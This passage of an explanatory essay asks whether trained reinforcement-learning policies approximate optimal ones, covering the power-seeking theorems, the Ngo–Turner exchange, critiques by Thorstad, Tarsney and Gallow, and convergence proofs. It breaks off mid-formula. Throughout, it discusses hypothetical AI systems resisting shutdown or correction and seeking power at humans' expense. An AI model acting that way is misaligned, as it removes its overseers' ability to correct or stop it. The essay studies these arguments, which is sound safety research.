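# Whether trained policies approximate the optimal policy for their training objective

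## What is an optimal policy, and why do arguments about AI risk use it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring its actions. The score is called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher. In many theoretical arguments about risks from advanced AI, researchers work out what an optimal policy would do, find that it would do something dangerous, and draw a conclusion about the systems that companies actually train. Those systems are neural networks adjusted in small steps, and the definition of an optimal policy doesn't guarantee that this process will produce one. How much these arguments reveal about real systems depends on how close training gets to an optimal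 policy and which conclusions still hold if it falls short.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction in a warehouse. If it turns left, it reaches a near shelf and collects a reward of 6, which ends the episode (one run of the task). If it turns right, it enters a corridor and collects no reward. In the corridor, a left turn leads to a far shelf with a reward of 10, which ends the episode, and a right turn leads back to the junction with no reward.

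This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. It consists of states (junction, corridor), actions (left, right), a reward for each action, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by the discount rate, γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². With γ at 0.9, turning right and then left gives a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while turning left at once gives 6. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A robot that takes ten steps a second with γ at 0.95 therefore plans as if the interaction will last about two seconds on average.

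The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state equals the largest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the value of the next state. The corridor's value is 10, so the junction's value is 9, the larger of 6 and 0.9 × 10. The optimal policy is therefore to go right, then left.

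*Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a policy's regret as the expected return of the optimal policy minus the expected return of that policy. A robot that wrongly turns left at the junction one time in ten, and otherwise acts optimally, has an expected return of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so its regret is 9 − 8.7 = 0.3. Many authors also use "regret" for the losses that accumulate while an agent is still learning, but the regret of the finished policy is the relevant measure for the question of where training ends.

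### How training adjusts a network

A small table can hold a policy for two states, but for chess positions or text, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters) that takes in a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each action. Nobody solves Bellman's equation exactly for problems of that size, so training uses samples instead. Suppose the robot's network begins by turning each way half the time in both places, which earns 6.58 on average. An episode that ends at the near shelf brings 6, slightly below average, so the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make a left turn at the junction less likely. An episode in which the robot turns right and then left brings 9, so the algorithm makes both turns more likely. Training repeats this many times, each time shifting the parameters in a direction that, judging by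 the latest samples, would raise the expected return. This method is called stochastic gradient ascent. It can learn only from what it samples. If the robot never enters the corridor, no episode contains the reward of 10, so training needs some exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences are not yet known.

The same terms apply to language models. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the network gives every possible token a probability. In the first stage of training, the objective is to predict existing text, so the updates lower a loss instead of raising a return. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, with a reward for a whole answer or a completed task.

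### Optimal for what, and among which policies?

A policy is optimal only for a specified problem, and small changes to the specification can change which policy is optimal. If γ drops to 0.5, the far shelf is worth only 5 from the junction, so the optimal robot turns left, toward the near shelf. At γ = 0.6 the two shelves are worth the same, so either turn is optimal, as is choosing between them at random with any probabilities. If the episode ends after one action, the near shelf is the better choice whatever the value of γ.

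The optimal policy depends just as much on what the robot can observe. Suppose the corridor is closed on half of all days, a robot that turns right on those days ends its episode with nothing, and a light at the junction shows whether the corridor is open. A robot with a camera goes right on open days and left on the others, for an average of 7.5 (with γ back at 0.9). A robot without a camera does best by always turning left, for 6. That policy is optimal for a robot that cannot see the light, so no amount of training could close the gap of 1.5. More generally, when an observation leaves out part of the state, a policy that reacts only to the current observation does worse than one that uses the whole history. Murphy adds that computing the best history-based policy is "wildly intractable", even for someone who knows exactly how the environment works.

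Training objectives also tend to contain more than the reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the objective as a performance term plus extra terms, such as penalties on large parameters or, in reinforcement learning, bonuses for exploration. A common addition for language models is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler; the KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference's.) Suppose the robot's reference policy turns left or right with equal probability at the junction, and a KL penalty of weight 3 applies there. The policy with the highest total score then turns right about 73 per cent of the time. Its regret is 0.81 on the reward alone but zero on the objective used in training. The robot's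 left turns, in about a quarter of its episodes, are therefore not a sign that training stopped short.

Finally, the optimum depends on which policies are compared. Suppose there is no penalty, and the robot's network is so crude that it gives the same probability of a left turn in both places, although its input distinguishes them. Always turning left earns 6, while always turning right earns nothing because the robot circles for ever. The best such network turns left about 59 per cent of the time and earns 6.62, which is 2.38 less than the unrestricted optimum. Maier and colleagues distinguish the best of all possible functions from the best that the architecture can represent. Theorists sometimes assume that there is no gap between the two. For example, the analysis in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) assumes that the model can represent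 an optimal policy.

Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that unrestricted optimality is the wrong standard. Choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. A chess program may be guaranteed to find the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under the standard they proposed instead, bounded optimality, an agent is optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment, and the 59 per cent robot already does.

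### Three questions about a trained policy

The question of whether a trained network approximates the optimal policy can mean at least three things, and these can have different answers even in the warehouse example.

The question can be about score, meaning how much less return the network gets than an optimal policy would on the training distribution (the situations the network met in training, weighted by how often it met them). This is regret again, and researchers can measure it wherever they know the optimum.

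The question can be whether the network behaves as an optimal policy would. If the reward at the near shelf is raised from 6 to 8.9, a robot that always turns left has a regret of only 0.1, about 1% of the available return, yet it never makes the optimal choice at the junction. How far a small regret limits such differences depends on how much return each one loses. Behavior usually matters more than regret for an argument about risk. If the prediction is that a trained system will resist being switched off because an optimal one would, a system that permits it is a counterexample, however small its regret.

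The question can also be about new situations that training didn't cover. With the original rewards and γ set to 0.5, turning left at the junction is optimal, and a robot that does so never enters the corridor. Two policies that both turn left but act differently in the corridor therefore earn the same 6, and if every training episode starts at the junction, both are optimal on the training distribution. If the robot is later placed in the corridor, one policy collects the 10 while the other turns back. Both earn the same reward in training, so which one training produces depends on the network's inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Maier and colleagues make the general point that vastly more predictors agree with a finite sample of data than are optimal for the process that produced it.

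*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure in new situations, incompetence and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy competently pursues something other than the intended goal. In the paper's example, an agent in a toy environment was rewarded for opening boxes, and each box took one key to open. There were more boxes than keys in training. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent still collected keys efficiently, although it could not use most of them. Collecting every key was good policy while keys were scarce, so it was impossible to tell from the training score whether the agent gathered keys to open boxes or for their own sake.

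### Why risk arguments start from the optimum

Optimal policies are useful partly because they can be studied without inspecting a system, or before anyone has built it. A goal and an environment together create secondary objectives, or incentives. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to identify, from a diagram of causes and effects, which variables an agent could gain by observing or controlling. A follow-up, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. If race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grade, an optimal predictor can have an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not an input. If the school is no longer an input, that incentive cannot arise. Gender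 creates no incentive because it has no bearing on grades in this example. The analysis requires only the diagram and the assumption of optimality.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) argues for applying such results to real systems. It holds that the objective need not correspond to anything identifiable inside the system, as long as treating the system as an optimiser of that objective predicts its behaviour well. That position is reasonable, but whether a given network meets this condition is an empirical matter that a diagram cannot show.

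The other reason is that training pushes policies towards the optimum. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They used optimal policies as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents". They concede that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, but respond that the field aims to improve policies towards optimality. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, though the theorems do not cover that generalisation. Early writers also had less to draw on. Ngo and colleagues note that most earlier writing on the danger relied on abstract concepts from classical AI and had little connection to modern machine learning.

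Recent work still models capable agents as optimal, although the original reason for doing so no longer applies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a very capable agent as one that knows its environment and executes the policy that maximises a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what its designers want. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, catastrophe comes only from extraordinary competence, and the right limit on capability yields good outcomes. In an argument of this form, a policy's distance from the optimum separates the safe cases from the catastrophic ones.

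Maier and colleagues call the step from objective to trained system the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argue that it fails in every realistic setting. They think the resulting mismatch between intention and behaviour is itself a source of danger once optimisation becomes strong. Such claims are hard to weigh partly because "optimising a reward" can mean either reaching its maximum or merely searching for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) explicitly adopts the weaker sense, in which optimising means running a search, such as gradient descent, that need not find even a local optimum.

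That training rewarded the right turn is a fact about the procedure that set the network's parameters. Separate evidence is needed to show that the network works out which turn will bring reward and takes it for that reason, because this is a claim about what the network computes. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses this distinction to argue that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that pursue reward, and that the theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy hold only under particular conditions.

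## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal policies?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, makes the best-known formal argument that begins from the optimum. It doesn't assume a particular goal, but fixes an environment, lets the reward vary, and counts how many reward functions make a given action optimal. If avoiding shutdown is optimal for most of them, whether that tells us anything about an actual agent depends on what is being counted.

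### Power as a number

Power, in the paper, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To turn this into a number, Turner and colleagues take a state, draw a reward function at random, and work out how much the state is worth to an agent that acts optimally for that reward. They average this over the possible draws and make two corrections. They subtract the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

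POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R, and E is the average over the draws of R. (Rewards belong to states in this setting, not to actions as in the warehouse.)

In the paper's running example, an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so POWER there is 2/3. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one and can visit the other at most every second step, so POWER there is about 0.59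 when γ is 0.9.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the shutdown state ever gives reward, shutdown has more POWER than any other state. A general claim that shutdown leaves an agent with little power therefore requires a way of comparing reward functions that doesn't favour some of them from the start.

### Orbits, and what "most" means

The paper defines "most" reward functions using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its values among the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues compare an orbit to an electorate in which each member votes for the action that it makes optimal. An action tends to be optimal, or is optimal for "most" reward functions, if in every orbit at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative.

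That is weaker than the everyday word suggests, because a tie is enough. The paper also shows that the reverse claim fails when the favoured action offers something the alternative can't match, so at least one orbit has a strict majority.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies this to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when the player will die if they turn left into a ghost. It reduces the game to three final outcomes: death, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, which together make up the orbit.

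| Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is optimal in two of the six permutations and survival in four. Any three different numbers would give the same split, because the optimal outcome is whichever gets the largest number. With one death among a hundred final outcomes, death would be optimal in one permutation out of a hundred. The general theorem in the 2021 version of the paper guarantees only that survival is optimal in at least as many permutations as death. Turner and colleagues asked whether a larger number of suitable swaps would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that it does.

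### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

One of the paper's results holds at every discount rate but needs an exact symmetry. In both rooms of the running example, the agent can stay in one place or alternate between two. In the right-hand room, it can also stay in the second place, which it can't do in the left-hand room. The options on the right therefore contain a copy of the options on the left, once the places swap names, so the theorem implies that going right tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER.

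Few realistic environments contain such exact copies. The broader result concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up, either in a state where it stays or in a loop that it repeats. If there are at least two states where the agent could stay for ever, then no single one of them can be optimal for more reward functions than all the other possible end points combined.

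The theorem implies that, for most reward functions, it isn't optimal for a robot to stay forever on one particular spot in a room, but the robot may still cross that spot. Shutdown is different because the model represents it as a state with no exit. An agent that will end up elsewhere can never enter it, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown altogether. In the full Pac-Man game, turning left leads to one "game over" screen, while other directions keep thousands of possible endings within reach.

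An action that gains POWER is not always the one that tends to be optimal, though the paper's title can suggest that it is. In an example from an appendix, one action leads to a position from which the agent can reach three resting places, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniformly random rewards, POWER is 3/4 in the first position and 2/3 in the second. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the best resting place is the one that the second can't reach.

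### Where the proof needs optimality

The Pac-Man count relies on a symmetry in the environment that lets us exchange death with an outcome that survival allows, such as the cherry. An optimal agent picks the outcome with the highest utility. If a utility function makes the agent pick death, then after the exchange the cherry has the highest utility and the agent picks the cherry. Two different utility functions remain different after the exchange, so every function that favours death has its own partner that favours survival. The functions that favour death therefore can't be in the majority.

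The second step fails for a Pac-Man that turns left whatever the utilities are, but it can also fail for an agent that is very nearly optimal. Suppose the utilities are 10, 9.9 and 0, and the agent picks death whenever death's utility is within 0.1 of the highest utility, and otherwise picks the best outcome. Its regret never exceeds 0.1, or one per cent of the best available score. Yet it dies in the four of six permutations where death is worth 10 or 9.9, while an optimal agent dies in only two.

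The agent's errors reverse the count because they are all in the same direction. If the agent instead tossed a coin between any two outcomes within 0.1 of each other, it would die in two of the six on average, as the optimal agent does. So the proof depends on the agent's choice changing when the utilities change, rather than on optimality as such. Turner and Tadepalli later built a more general theorem on that requirement.

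### The limits that the authors state

The theorems cover finite problems in which the agent sees the whole state. In most real tasks the agent sees only part of it, like the warehouse robot without a camera. Irregular chance events can also break the exact symmetry that the results need. Turner and colleagues leave the link between average-reward optimality and optimality at a discount rate slightly below 1 to future work. They still expect their main conclusions to apply to learned policies, which are rarely optimal.

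An example in Turner and colleagues' appendix gives a reason for caution about that expectation. An agent has 10 to the power of ten billion actions and can move to one of two positions. In the left position, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right position, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An optimal agent has more POWER on the right because it can choose among three final states there. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost never discover the two rare ones, so in practice it can reach only one final state on the right, compared with two on the left. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER for such agents, based on the best policy the agent knows. By that measure, the power-seeking move is to go left, so limited exploration changes which action counts as seeking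 power.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when the discount rate γ is close to 1. However, it gives no formal account of when a power-seeking policy disempowers anyone, and it states that its results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

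In an online exchange, Richard Ngo, first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, disputed Turner's claim that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals, meaning subgoals such as survival that serve almost any final goal. Ngo argued that this depends on how the agent develops. If developers trained a highly intelligent planner that had no goals yet on a random reward, it would probably acquire such subgoals. A randomly initialised network would more likely get stuck early in a local optimum and never come to represent goals. Turner accepted this and explained that the claim had been about optimal policies.

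Ngo then said that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. Ngo's example was that the best possible arrangement of human neurons for reproductive fitness would probably include vast inborn knowledge, and knowing this doesn't help predict what people do. This is a good argument against using an optimum to make detailed predictions. Coarse predictions have a mixed record. People mostly avoid death, as the optimum would suggest, but some take vows of celibacy. We can't tell from the optimum alone which of its features will survive in a creature that falls so far short of it.

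Turner answered that researchers often do train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. But Turner acknowledged that the proofs are for tabular methods, which store a separate entry for every state and nobody uses on large problems. Ngo rightly objected that almost none of the non-trivial guarantees extend to neural networks.

Turner also argued that anyone who thinks a design would be unsafe at the optimum but safe on realistic training paths should have "a strong story for why". This is a sensible rule for safety engineering, but it only assigns the burden of proof, and sometimes that burden can be met. For example, a robot that never enters a corridor can't learn to collect the reward at the far end. The rule also doesn't cover designs that are safe at the optimum but dangerous short of it, as a half-trained driver is.

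Ngo offered AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, as proof that one can understand a suboptimal policy without understanding the optimal one. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal StarCraft play but could say confidently that AlphaStar would not take over the world. That is true, but only because AlphaStar can do nothing except issue commands in a game. An optimal player would have the same limit, so the example doesn't distinguish suboptimal policies from optimal ones.

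Turner then compared the optimal agent to a physicist's spherical cow, a relaxed problem solved before adding the complications that matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications produce a different problem. He argued that an optimal policy for a large environment is a "cheat sheet" rather than a skill, and that computing it takes unlimited resources. He likened this to a model that gives the cow infinite weight and so predicts that it will swallow the hill.

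In response, Turner separated a bad inference from a much more plausible one. Suppose the laws of physics grant godlike powers to anyone who performs some convoluted series of actions. Performing them immediately would be optimal for almost any goal, but it would be silly to predict that a real agent will do so. The more plausible inference is that people can already see that an agent can achieve most goals better if it stays on, so a very intelligent agent should be able to see it too. This inference depends on the agent having goals about outcomes, planning for them, and knowing that shutdown would interrupt the plan, but it doesn't require the agent's policy to be optimal.

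Ngo's last objection was to that premise. He argued that the important question is how agents behave when they pursue the goals they learned in training, and that those goals may look nothing like a sample of reward functions. Perhaps gradient descent easily produces agents that follow rules but hardly ever produces agents that plan towards outcomes. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but still doubted that the idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

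Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, that Turner had been "very wrong" to disagree, and that the error had made Turner's work much less useful. The concession doesn't affect the mathematics. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to an agent that plans with an internal utility function over its own model of the world, but not when applied to optimal policies for a training reward. (*Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner's essay, makes the corresponding point about training.) On this reading, the orbit consists of goals that an agent might have ended up with, and we need to know how often training would produce each of them.

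### From most reward functions to actual agents

Before that concession, Turner had already used the count in an argument about risk. The doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reasoned that since most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The step from "most" to "very probably" treats the members of an orbit as equally likely. Turner and colleagues had noted that they may not be, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, though they added that this may be hard. Suppose that Pac-Man's developers can make training land in one of the top two rows of the table 95 per cent of the time. The count would still favour survival by four to two, but the probability of survival would be 5 per cent.

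Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality and asks what a claim about "most" permutations could mean for behaviour. The claim is irrelevant to how a particular agent behaves, because the agent maximises the values it has, not a rearrangement of them. It would matter a great deal if it meant that the designers or the environment could easily have been different enough to give the agent the rearranged values, but nothing in the theorems supports that interpretation.

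*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four outcomes, 18 make a crime the best choice, but nobody would conclude that the person was lucky to turn out harmless. Adding more crimes to the list would increase that share without making the person any more dangerous.

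The example is persuasive because we know a lot about how people grow up. We need similar knowledge about trained networks, and Thorstad looks for it in the moral competence of language models. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is better evidence of knowledge than of motivation, and the dissertation gives the standard reply that an AI may know what people want and still not do it.

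Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the risk argument also needs two premises, that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals and that an agent's goals are hard to verify before deployment. If both hold, nobody should be extremely confident that training has removed a default tendency to seek power. This is a more modest claim than the dissertation's. Thorstad is right that the count doesn't establish how likely a real agent is to resist shutdown, but it doesn't follow that the probability is low. Tarsney doesn't claim that it is high, and leaves open how hard alignment will be.

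#### Counting states, or comparing options?

Thorstad's Dreamland problem challenges the use of state counts. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can wander forever but from which it can never return. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. If the theorem's defenders accept that prediction, such a network offers an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, they have given up the state-counting on which the argument about shutdown relied.

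The same thing can happen in Pac-Man. If the game has three different "game over" screens, and each counts as a separate outcome alongside the cherry and the apple, death is optimal in 72 of the 120 permutations. This is because death now counts as three outcomes instead of one, even though the game is no more dangerous than before.

Tarsney's framework offers the best answer to this, because its simplest notion of power doesn't count states. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery that the other does, and at least one more. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, while a surviving agent can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and can usually get others too. Survival is therefore at least as good as destruction, whatever the agent's goals, and Tarsney proves that an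 agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries. If the additional lotteries surround the smaller set, practically every such agent will choose the larger set, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

The result relies on a good deal of idealisation. The agent must maximise expected utility perfectly, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. Doing nothing must have the same effects as being gone. The comparison is also between positions, and leaves out what the agent might lose in getting from one to the other. An agent that has to fight its operators to stay on may lose options that accepting shutdown would have left open. Tarsney grants that most real choices involve such trade-offs and that few of them will satisfy the definition.

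#### What random desires make likely

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what rationality alone would then make it likely to do. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more acts available, its choice is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value averages over several randomly valued outcomes, so it tends to be middling, and the highest-valued act is more often one with a definite result. Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's current desires and towards acts that allow more choices later.

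The last of these is close to Turner and colleagues' result about options, but Gallow denies that it amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and having more options than others can cause resentment. Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help with most people's goals, yet few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes time and is likely to fail. An agent whose only aim is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the view that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

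One can object that a single decision is the wrong test, because in a long game most agents with random goals would presumably gather technology and resources early and spend them later. Gallow answered that it matters how the agent handles a sequence of decisions. A resolute chooser picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, which turns the game into one big decision. A sophisticated chooser decides afresh at each point. Gallow was "not at all confident" about what random desires would lead to in a game of this kind. But even for a resolute chooser, if most of the available plans begin by gathering resources, then a randomly chosen favourite probably begins that way too. This argument counts plans where the Pac-Man argument counted states, so it has the same problem of how to count them.

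Tarsney proves that part of this disagreement has no general solution, because no ranking of positions by power can cover every case and still predict which positions random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid the disaster, to the second, where it avoids it with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position random agents are more likely to choose therefore depends on how many of them would be satisfied with most outcomes, and we can't work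 that out merely from being ignorant of their goals.

#### How much power, and at whose expense?

Even an agent that does seek power needn't be a threat. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk requires agents to pursue power enough to permanently disempower humanity, and that a theorem about shutdown doesn't establish this. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it. POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and it is as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales as to any other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly concede that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

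One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Power does come at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way, as might well happen between people and an AI with different goals.

The predictions are firmest where an agent has a realistic chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that this would attract most expected-utility maximisers, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required large sacrifices. The theorems would support few predictions in a world of many agents with comparable strength, where nobody could hope for that much control and a grab for power would carry serious risks. Tarsney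 does not claim that real agents' goals will be anything close to random, and training might reliably produce agents disinclined to take power.

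## Is gradient training guaranteed to reach the optimum?

Turner defended optimal policies partly by arguing that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to them. Such proofs exist, but they make assumptions about exploration, the accuracy of the gradient estimates and the length of training, and training large networks violates most of these. In the simplest cases, we can calculate exactly what goes wrong when one of the assumptions fails.

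### Tables and endless visits

The classic guarantee is for Q-learning. For every combination of state and action, the algorithm stores an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little towards the reward plus γ times the largest estimate for the next state. In the warehouse, the estimate for a right turn at the junction stays at zero until the robot has found the far shelf and the corridor's estimate has risen, and then it climbs towards 9. All the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if each combination has its own estimate, the updates shrink at a suitable rate, and the robot keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely.

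The robot can use any rule to choose its actions, as long as it keeps trying them all. Other methods learn only about the policy they are currently following. Singh et al. point out that a convergence proof for those methods has to specify the exploration in more detail, because each update depends heavily on the actions taken.

Real training runs are finite, so the number of samples needed for a good approximation matters more than convergence in the limit. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) shows that the number Q-learning needs grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about ten thousand. Q-learning also needs more samples as the rarest combination of state and action becomes rarer.

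Some tasks are hard for every algorithm. If exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, an algorithm can find it only by trying sequences. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any algorithm there is a task with A actions and T steps on which it needs at least T × (Aᵀ/2 − 1) steps of experience for an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions and 20 steps, that is about 35 billion steps of experience. They stress that this worst case is a poor predictor of practice, where the same algorithms often succeed.

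Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the older theory gives little guidance for large problems because it let the number of samples go to infinity. They write that complete and sharp results still exist only for fairly basic settings.

### The push on each action

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest case is a bandit, a task with a single decision and no later consequences. Each action a has a parameter θ(a), and the softmax function turns these parameters into probabilities, with π(a) proportional to exp(θ(a)).

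Raising θ(a) slightly raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of each other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). The expected reward is the sum of π(b)r(b) over all the actions. Its slope with respect to θ(a) is therefore π(a)r(a) minus π(a) times that same sum, which gives

push on a = π(a) × (r(a) − average reward).

Training raises the parameters of actions whose reward is above the policy's current average and lowers the others, in proportion to how often the policy already takes each action. The table shows the result for three actions from two starting points.

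| Reward of the action | Push from equal probabilities | Push from probabilities 0.001, 0.998, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.0008 |
| 0 | −0.211 | −0.0009 |

When training starts from equal probabilities, the average reward is 0.633, so the gradient for the best action is 1/3 × 0.367, or about 0.12. In the second case, the average reward is 0.899 and the best action has a probability of 0.001. Its reward is still 0.101 above the average, but its low probability reduces the gradient to about 0.0001.

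The second action also gets a push eight times as large as the best action's, because it is slightly better than the average and the policy takes it nearly all the time. As a result, the best action's probability falls even though its parameter rises. With a learning rate of 0.4 (the multiple of the push that each update adds), that probability drops to about 0.00055 over the first 12,000 updates and passes one half only after about 50,000. Starting from equal probabilities, the same algorithm passes one half after about 15 updates.

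The expected reward rises throughout, and during the long plateau the policy's regret is only about 0.1. After 10,000 updates, the policy earns 90 per cent of the maximum reward and would look finished to a developer checking the reward curve, but the best action is less likely than it was at the start.

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy came to favor the second action and took more than 7,000 updates to shift away from it.

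### What exact gradients guarantee

In these examples the push never reaches zero, so training eventually escapes. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that the value of a tabular softmax policy converges to the optimum in any finite Markov decision process, if the algorithm knows the exact gradient and training episodes can start in every state. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

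Mei and colleagues supplied one. For a bandit with K actions and equal starting probabilities, the regret after t updates is at most 5K²/t. With three actions, 4,500 updates are therefore enough for a regret of 0.01. From other starting points the bound is proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time in training. In the plateau example, 1/c² is over three million. For tasks with many states the bound is

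regret ≤ 16S / (c²(1 − γ)⁶t) × M² × 1/μ,

where S is the number of states and μ is the smallest probability of starting an episode in any of them. M measures mismatch: for each state, divide the share of time that an optimal policy spends there by the probability of starting there, and take the largest result. Mei and colleagues also proved that plain policy gradient can't improve on a rate of 1/t.

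It is easy to read a rate of 1/t as fast convergence, but everything depends on c, and c can be extremely small. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed tasks with at most three actions per state in which training needs at least

(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

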